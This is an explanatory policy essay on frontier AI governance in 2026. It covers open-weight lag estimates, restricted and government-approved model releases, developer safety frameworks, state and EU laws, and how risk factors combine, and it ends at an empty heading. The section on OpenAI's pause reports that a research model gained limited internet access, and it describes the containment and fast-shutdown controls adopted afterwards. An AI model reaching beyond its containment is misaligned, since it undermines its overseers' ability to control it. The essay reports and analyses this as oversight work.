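Two recent estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, estimated an overall lag of about three months (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). He used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

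The two estimates don't contradict each other, because an open-weight model can be close to the frontier on average but further behind in one skill, as GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to a decision about a model that is good at hacking. Raschka's is a better guide to how soon anyone with enough hardware will have access to the general abilities of a closed model.

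The lag between open-weight and closed models describes past releases, and one strong release can suddenly shorten it. It also measures only capability. An open-weight model that matches last spring's best closed model may still require expensive machines and someone who can set them up, so fewer people may be able to use it than its score suggests.

Raschka's comparison starts from closed models that the public can use, so it leaves out any time a developer first holds a model back. If a company gives its model to selected defenders two months before general release, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months after release, the defenders have had the model for five months. Developers' own staff often have even stronger models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart from METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead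 of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the strongest existing models than either lag suggests.

### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, most of them in cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI set up a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cyber model. According to Quartz (2026), the two companies at first decided for themselves whom to admit.

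Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by 1 May, US officials were beginning to shape who could use the most advanced AI systems. The government was already in dispute with Anthropic. Talks over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified settings had broken down earlier in the year, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

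In early June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government would see a covered model before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models were covered.

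The export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came ten days after the order. It barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but a nationality rule is hard to apply to a public service. A developer can use internet addresses to block a country, but not to tell whether a user in Texas is an American citizen.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes two announcements that followed on 26 June. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers. It said the model was below its own risk threshold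 and that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default".

By July about 100 organisations had approval to use Mythos 5. The government also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CNBC's sources said the programme would decide which companies could have early access to new models, including the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* agreed with CNBC's sources, because the government had blocked Anthropic's models in June and restored them only after weeks of negotiation. The episode makes it hard to accept that compliance is "voluntary", since a company that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market may well treat a request as an order.

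The government settled the details of its review in August but did not publish which models the review covered, where the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Leading developers accepted the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary in name only.

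In July, Google also limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and repairing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) explained that it did so because the model is dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves attack and defence. Google did not publish its selection criteria, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed out. In September it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners Google's most advanced cyber defence tools.

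On 30 September Google applied the approach to its main model, Gemini 4 Argon. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google withheld the model from the public and gave it first to a very small group of testers working on cyber defence. Google planned to expand access to its highest-paying subscribers once it was satisfied the model was robust enough.

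The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Anthropic had taken about two months to go from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, but in November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day. The government's framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered.

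### The case for restriction

The case for restricting access is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same skill as attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal exploit it, and the outcome depends partly on who gets the model first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as a "critical head start". The benefit can outlast the restriction, because people who get the model later can't exploit a flaw that a defender has already repaired.

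A developer that starts with a few customers can add more at any time, but a public release is harder to reverse. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, though this disrupts its customers, but it cannot undo the harm people have already done with the model, and it cannot withdraw published weights at all. Caution is therefore more valuable when nobody is sure what a model can do. OpenAI gave this reason for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in phases, because it thought the model might pose unforeseen risks when people combined it with other tools.

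Vetting also supplies some of the context that a model lacks, because a developer can ask to see a security tester's contract before opening the account. A developer with 100 customers can vet them properly and then monitor what they do, which would be much harder with 100 million.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Thirteen days is enough for a large software company to find serious flaws and repair some of them. A small hospital may need longer just to install the updates, and if it is not on the list, it gets the model on the same day as the attackers. The argument is weaker in biology, because defenders cannot protect a population from a new virus the way they would patch a program. Restricting access there mainly delays the danger, though the delay may still be useful.

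Restricting a model also becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up, because releasing the restricted model adds less risk and the restriction mostly affects honest users. David Sacks, formerly the White House official responsible for AI, made a version of this argument in July, after Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. He thought the United States would lose the AI race if it burdened its own companies with rules that other countries ignored. But Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on AISI's 32-step attack, so the United States still had a lead to protect in the skill that most worried the government.

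### Approved users, insiders and governments

Limiting a model to approved customers helps keep other people from using it, but does not protect against misuse by the customers themselves. Outsiders can still gain access if employees share passwords or thieves steal API keys. This risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has a 1% chance of letting an outsider use the model, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% with 20 organisations and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with 100. Such a failure is less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cut off the account when it notices.

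The developer's own staff can use its models without being on the customer list. Interviewed in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases developers have not put safeguards in place for internal use. If so, an employee with bad intentions may meet fewer obstacles than a customer of the public product, however strict the company is about whom it sells to. Internal use also exposes the developer to unwanted behaviour by its own models, and restricting who can be a customer does not prevent this.

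Writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. This is a serious objection to relying on restricted access, because vetting does little to protect against an approved customer whose intended use is itself dangerous.

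Governments are the clearest example, because they come first on most of the 2026 lists. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. This warning is weaker evidence than a documented abuse. But restricting a model to governments and trusted partners does nothing to reduce the risk, and an outside critic would have trouble finding out whether such surveillance had happened.

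### Concentrated access as a threat model

Giving fewer organisations access to a model usually reduces the expected harm from misuse by outsiders, but it can increase the expected harm from misuse by those who have or control access. If only a few organisations have a much more capable model than everyone else, they may be able to use it against people who have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. For example, an agency could find flaws in other people's systems and keep them secret, or a company could use its lead to shut out competitors. Whoever controls access can also reward some organisations by granting it and punish others by refusing it.

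In 2023 Solaiman thought that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, even when they close their systems to prevent harm. In 2026 much of the concern shifted to government power. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that a government that vets models before release gains immense leverage over developers because it can block their revenue. The institute warns that the government could ask for reasonable safety measures at first and later use the same leverage to restrict speech. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with no law or process behind its decisions.

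Nobody has shown that the administration traded access for political favours, but it did put pressure on Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk after talks over the terms of the Pentagon's use of its models failed. Google opened Argon to everyone within two weeks, and early users would find it difficult to build lasting power on so short a lead. The danger would be greater if a model stayed restricted to a short list of users for a year, or if it were so far ahead that open-weight developers could not catch up in months.

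How the gatekeeper chooses who gets access also matters. Two lists of 100 organisations may be equally good at keeping a model from criminals, but a gatekeeper that publishes its criteria has less room to favour particular organisations than one that draws up its list in secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their detailed tests classified and still publish a general threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them. This would do little to weaken security, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which models the government examines.

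### What outsiders can check

Restricted access makes it harder for independent researchers to check a developer's claims. When the government acted against Fable 5 in June, the security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos had read an analysis of Amazon's research on the model. Most other researchers could not have run a new test, because Anthropic had taken the model offline.

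Different kinds of research need different levels of access. A chat window is enough to test whether a model refuses a harmful request, although hidden filters may affect the result and the company may change the model without notice. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights themselves. Solaiman and colleagues add that a developer who selects researchers by field may exclude people whose contribution it could not have foreseen. This matters because outsiders may find problems that nobody at the company thought to look for.

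As a drastic remedy, Brinton would allow developers to use only publicly released models for their own research, so that the public could see how capable those models were. This rule would remove much of the gap between internal and public models, but it would give developers a reason to release models before they had finished making them safe. It would also shorten or end the head start for defenders.

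An option with fewer drawbacks is to separate access for customers from access for examiners. A developer can keep a model from the public and still let independent testers study it closely, provided they are free to publish what they find. The partners listed in 2026 are poorly suited to this role. Most are organisations that want to protect their own networks, and a telecommunications company repairing its software has little reason to publish an assessment of the model that found the flaws. Foreign government testers could do some of this work, as Britain's AISI already does, but Conner could not determine whether the unpublished American framework allows developers to share models with other governments.

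## Governance: who decides, who checks and who can intervene

An independent tester who finds a dangerous capability can report it, but usually cannot delay the model's release. Only someone with power over the model can do that. A rule about dangerous models therefore changes what happens only through a series of steps:

1. Someone sets a trigger in advance, such as a capability threshold.
2. Someone detects that a model has met it.
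3. Someone with the authority to act does so, by adding safeguards, delaying a release or halting training.
4. Failure to act has a cost, such as a fine or the loss of customers' trust.

Failures in setting the trigger, detecting it and acting on it compound. Suppose that the trigger covers 80% of the dangers that matter, that testers notice 80% of the cases in which a model meets it, and that the people in charge act on 80% of those. The rule then leads to action on only about half of the dangers (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), although no single step looks weak. A penalty for inaction gives people a reason to do all three steps well, but it can also backfire, because a company that will be fined for ignoring its own trigger has a reason to write one that its models are unlikely to meet.

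### When a step is missing

Without a trigger set in advance, people decide whether to act after they have seen the test results, when a launch date and substantial revenue may depend on the decision. Outsiders also cannot tell what would lead to action. The US government had the power to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but it had published no threshold from which Anthropic could have known when to expect this.

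A trigger works only if someone notices that a model has met it. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that late in its testing it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Mythos Preview had also reached the top of many objectively scored tests, so staff relied more on performance trends and colleagues' impressions. The wording of some triggers also makes it hard to tell whether a model has met them. Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it applies strong filters without settling the question. This is sensible when detection is poor, as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome to apply to a model that hasn't passed the threshold.

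Authority is often unclear even inside a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers' frameworks hedge major actions, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

If no one is penalised for failing to act, governance depends on goodwill. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to publish an analysis, required by that policy, of how a much more capable model changes its risk assessment. Whether or not the accusation is right, the main penalty for breaking a voluntary policy is this kind of criticism.

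### Two releases in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with strong hacking skills, but only one of the companies had a written cyber threshold in its main safety policy.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cyber capability. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

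OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, as High but not Critical. The model passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attack scenarios. In a longer test on widely used, well-defended software, it kept up research for several days and found credible memory flaws, but did not turn them into a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model was weak at judging which leads deserved more effort. The company used the longer test as evidence both that GPT-5.5 had reached High and that it had not reached Critical.

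The classification required safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model compares each response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Suspicious accounts go to automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI also reserved some help, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities, for vetted customers in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found these measures sufficient.

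OpenAI had already classed GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking as High before GPT-5.5 crossed the same threshold. It had developed its safeguards over several releases, and GPT-5.5 led it to strengthen them. Anterola and colleagues therefore overstate what changed in April when they say the threshold worked because GPT-5.5 crossed it and OpenAI responded with safeguards and a trusted-access programme. The case is still evidence that a written threshold can make a company act, though OpenAI was applying an existing policy to another model.

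Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP recognised that models might automate destructive cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the new version to 24 February 2026. On the same day, Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

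Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. The company decided to offer it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. The system card states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack more often than GPT-5.5 did. The size of the gap in April is unclear because OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while Anterola and colleagues cite the same card for two completions. On AISI's short expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate of any model when allowed five tries, but its lead was within the margin of error. The two models were similar enough that capability alone cannot explain the different responses.

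To comply with California law, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces risks, including cyber offence. The gap in its coverage of cyber risk was in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it uses to decide whether a model's catastrophic risks are acceptable.

### Rule and discretion compared

Anthropic's discretion led to a more cautious release than OpenAI's rule did, measured by how many people could use each model. OpenAI followed its rule and released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic, which had no threshold to follow, kept Mythos Preview from almost everyone. This restriction counts against the claim that Anthropic behaved recklessly.

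But outsiders could check OpenAI's rule by comparing its definition of High with the test results and seeing which safeguards followed. Anthropic's RSP made no promise about cyber risk, so outsiders had no such commitment to check. The company could have released Mythos Preview to the public on 7 April without crossing a cyber threshold in that policy. It could also have changed its mind a week later, for good reasons or bad ones. Restraint of this kind depends on the people in charge and on how much they stand to lose by it, and one case of it is weak evidence of what they would do if a competitor were taking their customers.

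The rule also left a lot to judgement. OpenAI's own advisory group decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical definition. Anthropic's written threshold was open to interpretation as well. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic accepted that, if the wording of its upper biological threshold is taken at face value, "many models already" give significant help. Anthropic said that this literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. It may well be right about the biology, but this means a model can meet the wording of a threshold without triggering any response, and the developer decides when that is acceptable.

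Companies also set different kinds of trigger. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's threshold is based on the additional harm a model would be expected to cause, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger based on completing the 32-step attack, and both April models would have met it.

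A shared trigger like this would have corrected the oddity that the model with the better score on the range faced no written cyber requirement. It would still have left developers to choose their response, since OpenAI's filters and Anthropic's short list of partners could both count as stronger safeguards. The April case is probably best read as showing that a minimum rule limits how careless a developer can be, while discretion lets the developer be more careful than the rule requires when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

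In July, OpenAI still applied its written thresholds in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classing all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, replacing version 3.1, which was in force when the company restricted Mythos Preview. It keeps the same main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that the law should require developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations, and to answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results".

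### What twelve safety frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers and records which of nine elements each one contains. The table groups METR's counts by what each element contributes.

| Purpose | Element | Policies containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a trigger | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Detecting it | Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
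| | A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Acting | Protection of model weights | 11 |
| | Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| | Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Oversight and upkeep | Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Six of the twelve policies contained all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The other six each lacked at least one. Amazon and xAI, for example, had capability thresholds but no conditions for halting development. Naver and Nvidia had halting conditions but no capability thresholds to determine when those conditions applied.

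Counting the elements a policy covers can make it look more complete than it is. METR correctly lists cyber operations among the dangers covered by Anthropic's RSP 2.2, because the policy discusses them, but that version left the cyber threshold undecided. A reader of METR's list in December 2025 would not have expected that, four months later, the policy would have no cyber trigger for Anthropic's most capable model.

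Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the French organisation SaferAI, examined twelve frameworks in more detail. They drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored every framework on each criterion, giving quotations and reasons for the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

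This last figure, which the study calls the peer ceiling, is more useful than the ranking because it is much harder to object to a practice that a competitor has already adopted. Companies can object that a young industry should not have to meet the standards of nuclear power, and the study accepts that low scores may be natural at this stage.

The gap between the median score and the peer ceiling was largest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling was 75%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 17% and 39%. Even the best developers do not yet know how to measure some of the risks well, so a company cannot simply copy a solution from them. For governance, companies can draw on other industries, which worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. But the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic,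 with 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The trigger itself also has weaknesses. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the usual list. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let standards slip across the industry.

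Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. A developer can weaken a commitment just before it would take effect. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models above its lower weapons threshold. According to its change log, the standard would no longer have to protect against sophisticated insiders. In the same month, Anthropic announced that it would treat Claude Opus 4 as having crossed that threshold, as a precaution. The change may have been justified, because insiders are very hard to defend against. Anthropic did at least record it, so outsiders could notice it.

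The scores measure what companies have written, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its document. They record whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and two careful readers could give different marks. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a developer with a different view of good risk management could reject it. A framework with a high total can still have gaps in specific areas. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, but its next version had no cyber threshold when Mythos Preview arrived.

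### What the laws require

Several governments now require developers to have a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains the approach behind California's law, SB 53. Policymakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims.

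New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties under New York's law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

| Instrument | Takes effect | Main requirements |
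|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| Code of Practice, EU | AI Act duties since August 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework; define measurable levels of risk |

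SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Their frameworks must also cover models used only inside the company. But each developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. The EU code is somewhat stricter about thresholds. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached, but the code does not specify where that level should be.

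The penalties in California follow from this design. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no shared minimum a developer could be fined for missing. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that finishes the 32-step attack once, then releases such a model a week too early. It has broken the law, but a company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" and released an identical model on the same day probably hasn't.

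New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company it covers. A fine of this size would rarely outweigh the profit from an early release, although the publicity or a company's wish to avoid stricter laws might.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its main purpose is to produce evidence, and that legislators do not yet know where to set a common threshold. Published frameworks let outsiders see which companies have made vague promises, and incident reports may show which promises were inadequate. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure. How much anyone will learn depends on decisions that California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks must be, because public bodies can verify very little if a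 developer may write that it will act "as appropriate".

Illinois goes further on checking with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Unlike a reader of a company's website, an auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised and gave the results to the right people. But if auditors may only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company that follows a weak framework will pass.

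Even a good audit does not determine who can stop a release. Anterola and colleagues argue that independent testers could already check models against a common cyber threshold, but that no existing body could enforce that threshold across companies. An enforcement body would need the power to demand evidence about safeguards, such as how often a vetting process admits the wrong people, and to impose consequences if the evidence did not support a company's claims.

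### The readiness of 24 countries

Some researchers have tried to measure how well prepared whole countries are. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the most detailed recent attempt. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries: 13 with high incomes, eight with upper-middle incomes, and three with lower-middle or low incomes. Researchers used public documents available by 31 August 2026 to rate each country on 22 indicators in six areas:

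- laws, institutions and resources;
- technical ability to test AI systems and limit what they can do;
- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks on companies;
- monitoring of risks and response to emergencies;
- accountability, including responsibility for AI agents and open models;
- cooperation with other countries, training and public involvement.

Each indicator has five grades, from S (the highest) to D, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements". The assessment does not rank countries or give them overall scores.

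Countries did best on institutions and worst on technical safety, verification and accountability. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a fifth had them for controlling how AI is deployed and what permissions it has, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. About two-thirds of countries had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery.

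These results suggest that governments are better at writing rules than at putting them into practice. The method tries to distinguish the two by giving the top grade for laws only to countries that have legislation and where an authority has issued a penalty, a ban or some other decision about a specific AI product. For indicators about implementation, researchers looked for records of enforcement, exercises or responses to real incidents since January 2024.

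A record that an authority acted does not show whether the action reduced risk. A country could ban a harmless chatbot, hold an emergency exercise every year and publish the reports without changing the danger from frontier models. To measure effects, researchers would need to know how quickly authorities learned of an incident, whether they could stop the system, and whether the same failure happened again. Little of this information is public. It would also be hard to find out how many attacks a rule had prevented.

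Because the assessment relies on public documents, a "No" means that researchers found no evidence in the listed sources. A government that handles incidents quietly can therefore look less prepared than one that publishes everything. The American review of frontier models would be difficult to grade fairly because its thresholds are secret. But foreign governments and the public cannot rely on arrangements they know nothing about, so secrecy is in some respects a weakness in governance as well as a gap in the data.

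The percentages also give every country the same weight. Only a few countries have a company that trains frontier models, and regulators elsewhere can block a product but cannot stop its training. The arrangements in the United States and China probably matter more to the risk from the next frontier model than the average of all 24 countries. The average is more informative about harms that happen where people use AI, such as fraud, which local authorities can address.

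### OpenAI's pause

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company used its own authority to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported at the time.

When OpenAI resumed, it had changed how it worked. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop the output of models in a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

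The pause is better evidence of working governance than a framework that only allows for one. People at OpenAI detected a problem, had the authority to stop expensive work, and used it. The pause also weakens the claim that competition rules out any pause, since OpenAI stopped for eleven days while its rivals were free to continue. The 35-second figure is also useful because it describes what the company can do in an emergency, and an outsider with access could test it.

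It is less reassuring that OpenAI acted after the model had gained access, so its safeguards had failed before its governance worked. A fast shutdown also helps only if someone orders it. If a model's activity goes unnoticed for a day, stopping it in 35 seconds rather than an hour makes little difference. An eleven-day pause is much less disruptive than an indefinite one, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found a problem it could not fix.

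OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Its staff knew the systems best, but they worked for the company that was losing time. An outside body could have checked the repairs before training restarted if it had known about the incident and had the power to demand answers. If the law had required OpenAI to report the incident, California's 15-day limit would have let it finish the pause first, while New York's 72-hour limit would have made it tell the state with more than a week of the pause left.

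## How the three factors combine

A more capable model is not always a more dangerous one, because its developer may sell it to fewer people or monitor it more closely. Whether this offsets the new danger depends on how capability, access and governance combine. Five relations cover most cases:

- Addition: separate risks add up to a total, and removing one leaves the others as they were. The expected harm from AI-assisted hacking and the expected harm from AI-assisted weapons work combine in this way.
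- Multiplication: each factor scales the effect of the others. If a model lets criminals attempt twice as many attacks and makes each one twice as likely to succeed, they do four times the harm.
- Gating: without one factor there is no risk of a given kind. A model with no network connection cannot break into a distant server, however good it is at hacking.
- Substitution: one safeguard makes up for another. Mythos 5.2 has looser filters than Fable 5.2, but Anthropic vets its users.
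- Feedback: a change in one factor alters a second, which then affects the first. If better safeguards let a developer open a model to more people, those people may find flaws in the safeguards, and the developer can repair them.

### When the factors multiply

Writers on AI risk often treat its causes as factors that multiply together. Sooch, in *The Frontier AI Risk Stack*, divides the subject into six layers and calls the interactions between them "often multiplicative". Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A chemical plant, for example, can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. But they add that the "×" merely indicates interaction, so the equation shows three ways to reduce a risk but not how much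 each would help.

Only quantities can literally be multiplied, such as the three terms of expected harm, which are the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each route, subtract what it would be without AI, and add up the differences. Suppose that criminals attempt 100 attacks a year without AI, that 10% succeed, and that each success does one unit of harm, for a total of 10 units. If AI doubles the number of attempts, the total rises to 20. If it also doubles the success rate, the total rises to 40. Once both changes have happened, a safeguard that reversed either one would prevent 20 units of harm, although each change on its own would have added only 10.

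For the same reason, there is no single correct way to divide the extra 30 units between the two changes. *CENTRY* (2026) still treats an AI system's risk as the sum of the risks from its data, hardware and models. It presents this as a practical way to diagnose problems and allocate a budget, and does not claim that the three risks are independent. That seems reasonable, as long as readers don't conclude that removing one would leave the other two unchanged.

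The product is exact for one route and one kind of attacker if the success rate is measured over the attacks people actually attempt and the harm is the average for those that succeed. It can be badly wrong when an analyst multiplies averages taken across different situations. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) makes this criticism of a formula used to prioritise protection of American infrastructure from terrorists, which did not adjust for correlations among its three terms.

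AI agents are a likely example of such a correlation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm as the product of three terms: how likely a harmful action is, how severe it is after any repairs, and how many records, accounts or dollars it can reach. A higher chance of detecting and repairing the damage in time lowers the severity term. However, a capable attacker suppresses logs and tries to act faster than the repair team, so this chance falls when the damage is greatest, a pattern known in finance as wrong-way risk.

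To see the size of the error, suppose that half of all attackers are ordinary and half are highly capable. Ordinary attackers threaten 10 units of damage each, and defenders prevent 90% of it. Highly capable attackers threaten 100 units each, and defenders prevent 20% of it. Multiplying the average threat (55 units) by the average share that gets through (45%) gives about 25 units of harm per attack. The true average is 40.5, because ordinary attackers do one unit of harm and highly capable ones do 80.

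Capability, access and governance are even harder to treat as numbers that can be multiplied together. They have no units, so a governance score of 0.4 has no clear meaning. A gain in capability can also change the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage at once. Formulas built from scores can hide arbitrary choices too. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework that multiplies a hazard's frequency by the sum of its duration and speed of onset, then by the sum of its detectability and predictability. If duration and speed have the same scale, a brief, sudden failure can score the same as a permanent one that develops slowly. Multiplying duration and speed instead of adding them could change which hazards rank highest.

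The claim that the factors multiply is therefore sound for a single threat model with measured quantities. For AI risk as a whole, it means little more than that the factors affect one another.

### Gates and substitutes

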